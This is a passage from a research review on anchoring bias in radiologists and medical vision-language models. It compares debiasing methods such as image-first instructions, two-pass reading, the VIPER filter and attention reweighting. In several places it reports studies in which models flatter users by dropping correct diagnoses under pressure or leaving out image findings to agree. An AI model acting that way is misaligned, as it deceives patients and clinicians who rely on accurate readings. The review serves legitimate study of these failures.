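Gupta and colleagues also found signs that sycophancy and anchoring are separate inside the models. For each kind of cue, they found the direction in a model's internal activity that best distinguished cases where it followed the cue from cases where it did not. They then compared the direction for an answer suggested by the user with the direction for an answer that appeared to be the model's own earlier one. The similarity was between −0.25 and 0.40 for the five tuned models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A remedy for sycophancy might therefore do little for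 a model that sticks to its own first diagnosis.

### Words that make themselves more likely

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that language models give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one, an effect they call "contextual entrainment". For example, a true statement about Tokyo can make a model more likely to answer "Tokyo" when asked for China's capital, a problem that *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines. Niu and colleagues traced the effect to certain attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. When they switched those heads off, the models answered much more as they would have without the distracting text.

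*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found the same effect for whole sentences in 26 models. Even a false sentence became more probable once it was in the prompt. Between 2% and 4% of attention heads controlled the effect, which was weaker in larger models.

Models can learn entrainment from unbiased writers, because ordinary documents repeat their own words and a model predicts them better if it gives repeated words a higher probability. If entrainment explains much of the anchoring on prior reports, a report that says "no pneumonia" should also make a model more likely to diagnose pneumonia, an error we wouldn't expect from a radiologist. This may have happened in the dementia case, where most models apparently treated a patient's denial of seeing phantoms as a symptom. Researchers could easily test this by adding negated findings to the reports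 in an X-ray benchmark.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, looked for where in a model anchors act. They ran Llama 3.1 normally, ran it again with a corrupted input, and then restored individual internal values from the first run to see which brought back the original answer. The values at the anchor's position mattered only in the early layers, so Huang and colleagues describe anchoring as shallow. But they traced only ten questions, all chosen because the model had anchored on them. Owusu and colleagues also found that the relevant connections were concentrated in the earlier layers of Llama, but in Qwen they were in the middle and later layers.

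Even in Llama, "early" may not mean "superficial". A model has to copy information from the anchor's position to the position where it writes the answer. After that, the values at the anchor's position no longer matter, whether the model's later processing of the number is simple or complex.

Huang and colleagues' results for different models are more useful for distinguishing the causes. Their anchors were either an irrelevant number or a question, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. Such a question could reasonably count as a hint, because people seldom ask whether a quantity is above a wildly implausible figure.

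| Model | Questions anchored by an irrelevant number | Questions anchored by a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 61.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters, with reasoning | 5.0% | 33.3% |

The two columns use different thresholds, so only the trend within each is meaningful. The effect of irrelevant numbers almost disappeared in the largest model, while the effect of comparisons fell by only a third. Qwen3 is also newer and reasons before it answers, so size may not be the reason. Still, the pattern suggests that entrainment explains less of the anchoring in strong models, and reliance on apparently relevant text explains more.

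### Labels from radiologists who knew the history

The evidence so far comes from general-purpose models and everyday questions. Models trained on radiology reports can learn radiologists' biases more directly, because the reports serve as the correct answers in training.

*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) studied models that see only the image. The labels came from MIMIC-CXR, where software extracts them from the radiologists' reports. Wang and colleagues first tried to predict the labels using only discharge summaries from the patients' earlier hospital stays. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.58 for an enlarged mediastinum (the central part of the chest) to 0.76 for a lung lesion. Words such as "rib" and "clavicle" helped predict a fracture.

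They then trained an image model on 167,291 X-rays and tested it on pairs of patients, one with the label and one without, whose earlier records implied the same risk. For all 13 labels, the model did worse on these pairs than on the full test set. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had partly been inferring the patient's history from the image. An image can reveal a lot about that history. In earlier work they cite, models did well at detecting a collapsed lung partly because many of the patients already had a chest drain, the treatment for it.

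The drop could simply reflect a harder task. Matching replaces many of the healthy patients with sick ones who don't have the condition in question, and their X-rays are harder to tell apart from those of patients who do. A model that looked only for genuine signs of disease would also do worse on them.

A model that infers the history from a chest drain isn't anchoring on text. The labels are a more important source of anchoring because they may contain the radiologists' errors. In the bronchiolitis experiment, for example, the experts reported more features on healthy children's X-rays when the history suggested illness. A model trained on the histories, the images and those readings would learn to report more disease on the same X-ray when the history mentions a cough.

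The same could happen with prior reports. Suppose a finding in an old report is still present 80% of the time, but radiologists who have read the old report mention it again 90% of the time. A model trained to write new reports like theirs will learn to repeat the finding 90% of the time. If researchers then score the model against radiologists' reports, the excess repeats will count as correct. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

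### Earlier examinations that never took place

There is clear evidence that models learn to refer to earlier examinations from radiologists' reports. Systems that write reports from a single X-ray often compare it with an earlier examination they never received. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) drew attention to this problem. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) explains that radiologists write "unchanged" or "new from prior exam" because they have the earlier images, and that a model trained on their reports without those images learns to write the same phrases.

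Editing the training reports changes how often a model refers to earlier examinations. This is much stronger evidence that the model learned the habit from the reports than a resemblance between models and people would be. Ramesh and colleagues used language models to remove references to earlier examinations from MIMIC-CXR and retrained a report-writing system on the result. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which 43.0% of the generated reports initially referred to an earlier report that the model had not seen. After the researchers deleted such sentences from the training reports and retrained the model, the references fell by 99.8%, to fewer than one report in 1,000. The model's score for identifying findings fell by 4.0%.

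These models inherited the word "unchanged" from radiologists, but probably not the judgement behind it. A radiologist who writes "unchanged" has compared two images and may have trusted the first report too much. The models had no earlier report to anchor on, and they write "unchanged" because the word often appears at that point in a report.

Removing the phrases only slightly reduced the model's diagnostic accuracy, which supports this reading. Some of that loss may even have come from deleting whole sentences, which can also remove current findings. For example, "unchanged pleural effusion" refers to an earlier examination but also indicates that there is fluid around the lung.

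*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) describes a different fix, in which preference training discouraged the phrases after the model had learned them. In an expert review of 33 cases, the share of reports that mentioned an earlier examination fell from 33% to between 18% and 24%, depending on the version. The share with a major error was 64% before the change and 64%, 70% and 85% in the three versions after it, so it may not always be easy to change the wording without affecting the content. However, the rise from 64% to 85% is a difference of only seven reports.

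The word "unchanged" could still affect how the model describes the rest of the image. Radiologists probably use it more for mild, long-standing findings than for emergencies, so a model that has just written it may go on to use milder terms. Comparing the findings a model reports for the same X-rays before and after the phrases disappear would show whether this happens.

### Training the same model on different readings

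To test whether models also learn from reports to rely too heavily on the history, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on reports by radiologists who knew the history and one on reports by radiologists who did not. They might use 20,000 chest X-rays from patients who had a CT scan within a day. Two radiologists would read each X-ray, and one of them, chosen at random, would see the history. At a minute per X-ray, each set of readings would take about 333 hours. Recording the readings as a fixed list of findings would keep phrases such as "unchanged" out of the training data.

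All the models should start untrained, because a general-purpose model has already learned from a great deal of text by people who knew the history. Every model would receive the image and the history, and only the answers it learned to give would differ:

| Training answers | What the model can learn about the history |
|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists who knew the history | How it relates to disease, and how radiologists respond to it |
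| Readings by radiologists who did not | How it relates to disease, as far as they could see disease on the film |
| Diagnoses from the CT scans | How it relates to disease |

The CT diagnoses are necessary because radiologists who know the history should use it to some extent. Comparing only the two sets of readings wouldn't separate this sensible use from anchoring. Each version would also need several random seeds, given how much the anchoring scores varied between Itzhak and colleagues' runs.

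The researchers would then give all the models new X-rays with true and false indications and measure how much weight each model gave the indication. If models imitate radiologists' anchoring, those trained on the informed readings should give the indication more weight than those trained on the CT diagnoses, by about as much as the radiologists themselves overweighted it. If models only learn how reliable the indication is, both groups should give it about the same weight. If attention causes the anchoring, even the models trained on CT diagnoses should give the indication too much weight. Rewards for agreement could not affect these results, because none of the models would have had preference training. Researchers could add preference training afterwards and measure the change.

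A cheaper version would need no new readings. Researchers could start with the CT diagnoses, change some of them to agree with the history, as an anchored radiologist might, and check whether the trained model's reliance on the history rose to match. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) made a similar edit, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in a model's training data, which changed how the phrase affected the model's behaviour. A rise in reliance would show that training data can pass on excess reliance on the history, but researchers would still need real readings to show that radiologists' reports do so.

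## Choosing debiasing methods and checking whether they transfer

A hospital can try to prevent anchoring without knowing what causes it. Many of the methods proposed for radiologists, such as reading the image before the text, have obvious counterparts for models. A method transfers if it makes both radiologists and models less likely to follow false context while still letting them benefit from true context. Most trials have tested only the effect on false context. This is a serious gap, because the easiest way to reduce errors from false context is to make readers ignore all context, including what is true.

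### How ignoring the text can pass for a remedy

Deleting every preliminary note would cut a model's switch-to-wrong rate for notes in MC-CXR to zero, but it would be a bad idea if most notes were right. A fair check needs the model's accuracy with both kinds of context, and the share r of the context that is reliable:

accuracy in use = r × accuracy with reliable context + (1 − r) × accuracy with misleading context

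In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the 73 X-rays it had read correctly without context and told it to prefer the image whenever the context disagreed with it. Misleading notes then overturned 41.1% of its correct answers instead of 76.7%, and misleading prior reports overturned 37.0% instead of 54.8%. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the test with reliable context, so it is unknown whether the instruction also makes the model less able to benefit from context that is correct.

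We can work out how much it could afford to cost. The instruction saved 26 correct answers when the notes were misleading. If it changed nothing on the other 167 X-rays, accuracy with misleading notes would rise from 10.8% to 21.7%. The table compares this with two other policies, and tries two guesses about the effect on reliable notes:

| Policy | Reliable notes | Misleading notes | In use, 90% reliable | In use, 50% reliable |
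|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 70.8% | 10.8% | 64.8% | 40.8% |
| Delete every note | 30.4% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| Instruction, if it costs nothing | 70.8% | 21.7% | 65.9% | 46.3% |
| Instruction, if it undoes a quarter of the benefit of reliable notes | 60.7% | 21.7% | 56.8% | 41.2% |

If 90% of notes are reliable, the instruction stops being worthwhile once it loses three of the 170 correct answers that GPT-5.5 gave with reliable notes. The margin would be wider with real notes, because MC-CXR's reliable notes gave away the answer, which made their benefit unusually large. Still, an instruction to prefer the image could easily lose more correct answers than it saves when the model reads the image correctly only 30% of the time.

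It also helps to know whether a method makes readers distrust all text (a shift in threshold) or only bad text (better discrimination). To tell which, we can divide the odds that a reader follows correct advice by the odds that the same reader follows wrong advice. A method that only makes readers more sceptical lowers both odds and leaves the ratio about the same, while one that helps them recognise bad advice raises it.

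### Reading the image before the text

Radiologists often hear that they should look at the image first. Brady (2023), in *How to reduce reporting errors in radiology*, recommends doing so before reading the clinical information, to protect against a suggestive request, but admits that some of the listed corrections aren't feasible in ordinary practice. *Let us talk about mistakes* gives similar advice about prior reports.

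For clinical history, however, the best evidence favors giving it to readers before they look at the image. Berbaum and colleagues (1994) had nine readers interpret 64 chest and abdominal X-rays of children under three conditions. Castillo and colleagues report the study's accuracy scores as 0.745 when readers had the history before they looked, 0.693 when they received it afterwards, and 0.675 when they never received it. Delaying the history therefore removed about three quarters of its benefit, and the small gain that remained could have been due to chance.

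Those histories were all appropriate to the patient, so the experiment could measure only the accuracy lost by delaying them. Any benefit would have to come from cases with false histories. If one history in ten were false, delaying it would have to raise accuracy on those cases by roughly 0.47, about nine times the loss on the rest, to keep overall accuracy the same. A gain that large seems implausible.

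Readers don't need an opinion to know where to look, as they do a history. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of when an AI tool's opinion is shown, using 19 veterinary radiologists who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the tool's output from the start. The other eight had to record their own answers first and could revise them after seeing it.

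The tool displayed its confidence in each finding and added a red triangle when that confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw everything at once reported 48% of the findings just above that threshold and 20% of those just below it. Those who committed first reported 40% and 25%. The tool's confidence was nearly the same on either side of the threshold, so the larger jump in the first group is good evidence that the triangle had more influence than it should have.

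Committing first reduced this influence but also reduced the benefit of good advice. For the findings on which experts usually agree, the results were:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was visible from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Accuracy when the radiologist committed first | 94% | 66% |

Committing first lost 2 points when the AI was right and gained 4 when it was wrong, so it would help overall only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings. In the first group, the odds of following the AI were about 39 times as high when it was right as when it was wrong, compared with about 30 times in the second. Committing first doesn't seem to have helped the radiologists recognise the AI's errors. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing its output, so they mostly ignored it. However, both differences in the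 table are small enough to be due to chance.

A much larger test comes from breast screening in England, where two people read each mammogram and some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the mammograms of 1,119,191 women. On a woman's first screen, when the first reader wanted to recall her for more tests, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader did not want to recall her, hiding the decision made no difference.

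The centres' final recall rate was 3.96% when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when not, and they found about the same number of cancers either way. Some of that difference was not due to blinding, because first readers, who made their decisions before the second readers, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%). Blinding was also associated with fewer recalls at the six centres that used both methods.

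How disagreements between readers are settled also matters. At the English centres, a third reader or a group decided. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch programme without this step, in which blinding raised the share of cancers caught from 76% to 83% but led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes another problem with blinding in Britain, where the software lets the second reader remove it.

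Human readers, then, should probably see the history early and other readers' conclusions late. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* similarly recommends that, by default, software that marks suspicious areas be used to confirm a reader's search rather than guide it.

### Telling a model to look first is not the same as making it

A model that receives the image and text together processes both before it writes anything, so telling it to put the image first doesn't reproduce what happens when a radiologist leaves the report unopened. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.5 that the image was the primary evidence, misleading prior reports overturned 57.5% of its correct answers, compared with 54.8% without the instruction. Misleading notes overturned 75.3% with the instruction and 76.7% without it. The instruction had no clear effect in either case. The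 instruction that worked also told the model what to do when the image and text disagreed.

A true two-pass design would send the model the image alone, store its answer, and only then supply the text. This is easier with a model than with a person, because the software can guarantee that the model hasn't seen the report when it first answers. Nobody seems to have tested this design properly as a remedy in medical vision-language models. Benchmarks such as MC-CXR already collect both answers, but only to measure the harm the text does, not to prevent it.

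The difficulty is what to do when the two answers differ. If the model chooses between them, it may drop the first one, because models often give up a correct answer when the conversation suggests another. The veterinary radiologists did the opposite, keeping about 95% of their answers when they disagreed with the AI. Software could instead refer every disagreement to a radiologist. With GPT-5.5 in MC-CXR, that would mean referring at least 40% of X-rays even if every note were reliable, because reliable notes raise its accuracy by 40 points. Referral would be practical only with a model that read X-rays much better.

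### Warnings, checklists and training

*CogBias* (2026) summarises research in which people still anchored after being warned. Training doctors to recognise biases has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins, in which mental health professionals made fewer errors on written cases after training, and a study by Sherbino, in which training did not help medical students.

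Reviewers disagree about how well debiasing training works. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, judges that the research tends to show a benefit across a variety of outcomes. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, conclude that the training has made doctors more aware of biases but has largely failed to improve their performance. Both could be right if awareness counts as an outcome. There is also little good evidence. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* found 13 studies, of which only one was a randomised trial and five were on cognitive bias.

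O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist called SLOW. After each of ten cases, it prompted doctors and medical students to consider whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite might be true, and what the worst case would be. Only the "opposite" prompt was aimed at anchoring. Participants who used the checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for those who did not use it.

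The trial had 76 participants instead of the planned 168, and about three quarters of those who started dropped out. Even so, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more, so an improvement of one case in ten, which O'Sullivan and Schofield had apparently hoped for, is unlikely. In separate interviews, doctors liked the tool and felt that it helped them, which is a good reason not to judge these methods by users' opinions.

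Checklists can also reduce confidence without changing many answers. *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* tested one on radiographers reading X-rays with AI assistance. Their certainty fell by 20–40%, but only three changed their diagnosis. Lower certainty might be useful if it leads readers to ask for a second opinion.

### Models respond more to instructions

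The results for models look better. According to RSNA, Dietrich tried two remedies for misleading prompts in radiology exam questions. A "bias audit" told the model to identify and disregard misleading cues before answering. The one-shot method showed it one example of a biased prompt that had led to a wrong answer and asked it not to repeat the error.

| Remedy | Gain on text questions | Gain on questions with images |
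|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | 5.6 points | 15.8 points |
| One-shot example | 4.0 points | 24.9 points |

If these gains are averages over the three kinds of misleading prompt, the remedies recovered between about a third and three fifths of the lost accuracy. The models would then have answered about 41% of the image questions correctly with the example, still far below the 59.5% without a misleading prompt.

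Sample cases also worked better than instructions in *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases*. An instruction to counteract bias cut the odds of a biased response to 0.6 times their previous level for both Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. Adding sample cases cut them to 0.1 times for Llama and 0.25 times for Qwen.

But every hint in these tests was false, so the examples may have taught the models to rule out whatever answer the hint suggested, which works only in the tests. On questions with four options, a model guessing at random would average 25%, or 33% if it first ruled out the suggested answer. A model that treated real prior reports this way would be worse than one that anchored on them. Including some true hints in both the examples and the tests would show whether this had happened.

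Nadkarni and Omar tested two opposite instructions on their main panel of 20 models, using all 100 of their written cases:

| Instruction | Lure chosen without the detail | Lure chosen with the detail | Correct with the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most probable diagnosis | 23.1% | 57.9% | 35.4% |
| Prioritise common causes and the whole presentation | 16.7% | 35.1% | 57.1% |
| Avoid missing rare or serious diagnoses | 48.1% | 75.1% | 18.9% |

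The instruction about common causes nearly halved the effect of the added detail, from a 35-point rise to an 18-point rise. It also made the models choose the lure less often when there was no detail, so part of the improvement is a general shift away from rarer diagnoses. With the instruction, the detail no longer reduced Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy, which was 75.0% with the detail and 74.8% without it.

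The test favoured this instruction in two ways. The instruction warned against relying on travel, animal exposure, family history and occupation, which are much the same kinds of detail as the researchers had added to the cases. The lure was also never the right answer, so becoming reluctant to choose it could not lower the models' scores. In practice, that reluctance could lead a model to miss malaria in a traveller who has it. The instruction did allow for details that materially changed the probability of a diagnosis, but no case tested whether the models could recognise such details.

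The trials don't support the conclusion that warnings work on models but not on people, or that the two biases therefore have different causes, because the interventions were too different to compare. The models' instruction described the specific trap they were about to meet, while the SLOW checklist consisted of general questions. One of those questions, about the worst case, resembles the instruction that made models choose the lure more often, so parts of the checklist may have counteracted each other.

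### More time to think

Slowing down is a popular remedy for bias in people. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* suggests that fairly simple measures may reduce anchoring, such as waiting before the final decision or having to consider several diagnoses at the start. Reducing confirmation bias may require a deliberate search for contrary evidence. The SLOW trial provides little evidence about whether delay helps, because its checklist didn't make people significantly slower.

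The nearest equivalent for models is step-by-step reasoning, but its effect on anchoring varies between studies. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told seller models to use anchoring in price negotiations and found that reasoning models were less susceptible. The largest reasoning model in Huang and colleagues' tests of random numbers also anchored less. But *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites a study by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models still anchored when asked to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

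Most of these comparisons involve different models, which can differ in many ways besides how long they reason. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* controlled for this better by comparing reasoning models from four families with matched versions that did not reason, and by varying the limit on reasoning from zero to 8,192 tokens. The reasoning models were no less biased, and bias did not reliably fall as they reasoned for longer. Anchoring was the only one of six biases that ran in the same direction as in people. The experiment used 30 scenarios for all six biases, so the anchoring result rests on only a handful.

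On the medical exam questions, reasoning made models more accurate but not consistently less biased. The reasoning version of Llama had 4.0 times the ordinary version's odds of a correct answer, but frequency and recency hints affected it more. The recency hint roughly halved its advantage, so if the 4.0 applies to questions without hints, the reasoning version would still have had about twice the ordinary version's odds with that hint. A hospital would then prefer the reasoning version even though it is more biased by this measure.

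These findings might be compatible if reasoning helps a model reject an anchor only when it has better evidence to reason from. Reasoning can show that a random number is irrelevant. But a note that names a plausible diagnosis becomes a premise for the reasoning, and a model that reads the X-ray poorly has little evidence to counter it. In Dietrich's tests, misleading prompts hurt the non-reasoning models disproportionately on questions with images, but the reasoning models were also better at the questions, so the result doesn't settle whether this explanation is right.

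### Removing the conclusion and keeping the facts

A filter could remove another person's conclusion from the text and leave the rest. In Schön and colleagues' study, radiologists found more tumours with requests edited this way than with no request. The study didn't test unedited requests, so we don't know how much useful information the editing removed or how much anchoring it prevented.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, developed a filter for models called VIPER. In a single prompt, it tells the model to summarise the objective facts of the case, leaving out any criticism, appeals to authority or emotional pressure, and then to answer from the summary. They tested it on questions where such pressure had made a model abandon a correct answer, and counted how often each remedy restored it:

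| Remedy | Correct answers restored, average of 16 models |
|---|---|
| Filter the text, then answer (VIPER) | 40.6% |
| Act as a confident expert | 35.8% |
| Focus on the image | 24.9% |
| Reason step by step | 24.5% |

The filter beat telling the model to be confident by only about 5 points. All of these figures are probably too high, because every case began with a wrong answer, so changing the prompt could only raise the score or leave it the same. When Lee and colleagues reran their original prompt unchanged on GPT-5.5, 8 of 73 answers given with misleading notes changed. Xu and colleagues' test needed a harmless rewording as a control.

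VIPER also isn't a true two-pass design, because the model has already read the misleading text when it writes the summary. Xu and colleagues noticed that some models left out features of the image to agree with the person applying pressure. The filter was weakest against mimicry and corrections from an apparent expert, the kinds of pressure most like a colleague's report. Because the pressure contained no clinical information, the test could not show whether the filter would also discard useful information.

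### Changing how the model divides its attention

Researchers can change a model's internal calculations directly, which they can't do with people. *The Cost of Context* (Jung and Wang, 2026) studied systems that search a database for relevant documents and add them to the prompt. It found that the added text drew the model's attention away from the image and made its remaining attention to the image less focused.

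The proposed remedy, BAIR, requires no retraining. It first runs the model without the documents and measures how much of the model's attention goes to the image and how concentrated that attention is. It then runs the model with the documents and, just before the first word of the answer, adjusts the attention values towards those from the first run. It also reduces the extra attention that models tend to give to the beginning or end of a text.

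Unusually, Jung and Wang measured both sides. They had MedGemma write a report on each chest X-ray with five documents in the prompt, of which one was the correct report for that X-ray and four were distractors.

| Method | Wrong readings the documents corrected | Right readings the documents spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 28.00% | 13.56% |
| Instruction to focus on the image | 26.68% | 14.13% |
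| BAIR | 24.25% | 8.40% |

The instruction to focus on the image made both columns slightly worse, much like the image-first instruction in MC-CXR. BAIR prevented many of the spoiled readings but also some of the corrections. With BAIR, the odds of a correction rose from about 2.5 to 3.5 times the odds of a spoiled reading, so general distrust of the text doesn't fully explain the effect.

BAIR saves about 5.2 of every 100 readings that were right without the documents and loses about 3.8 of every 100 that were wrong, so it helps only if the model reads more than about 42% of X-rays correctly on its own. MedGemma gained because its average score without the documents was 63.8%. A model that scored 30% would get about one more reading in 100 wrong if BAIR affected it at the same rates.

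### Making the reader better

Mamede and colleagues tried to improve doctors' knowledge instead of their awareness of bias. Ninety-one Brazilian residents practised on written cases of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. For each case, they listed the findings for and against several diagnoses, picked out the findings that best distinguished those diagnoses, and compared their lists with experts'.

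A week later, the researchers showed the residents a case of inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, then gave them new cases that looked similar but had other causes. Residents who had practised on the relevant diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 on these misleading cases, compared with 0.24 for the other residents. They also gave the earlier case's diagnosis half as often. The two groups did not differ significantly on cases that did not resemble the earlier one.

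This was availability bias, the tendency to choose a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, rather than anchoring on a report. But the same logic should apply to anchoring, since a reader who knows which findings separate two diseases has stronger evidence to weigh against a misleading suggestion. Teaching those findings also avoids the main danger of the other remedies, which is making readers distrust true context.

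For models, the equivalent would be training on images that distinguish easily confused diagnoses. General medical training doesn't seem to be enough. In Xu and colleagues' tests, pressure changed 70.5% of the medical models' correct answers and 43.6% of the commercial models', and the medical models were less accurate to begin with. Neuro-VL's results on brain scans are more encouraging, but its training also included examples of correcting users' false assumptions. Retraining it without those examples would show whether reading the scans well is enough.

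### Testing one remedy on both groups

None of these studies gave people and models the same remedy on the same cases. This would be easy to do with the Mount Sinai cases, because the instruction about common causes is only a few sentences long and could be given to both clinicians and models.

Each clinician could answer 24 cases, as in the original study. In 12, the added detail would point to a wrong diagnosis, and in the other 12 it would point to the right one, such as malaria in a traveller whose blood test later confirmed it. Half of the clinicians would receive the instruction and half the neutral version. The models would answer every case under both conditions.

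In the original study, clinicians chose the lure 27.8% of the time when the detail was present. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to half that rate, a study would need about 130 misleading cases per group if all the answers were independent. If answers from the same clinician had a correlation of 0.2, it would need about 416 cases, or 35 clinicians, per group.

The instruction would transfer if, for both clinicians and models, it prevented more errors on the misleading cases than it added on the helpful ones, with each kind weighted by how often it occurs in practice. If it made clinicians more selective but made models reject every unusual detail, both could improve equally on the misleading cases, and the difference would appear only on the helpful ones.
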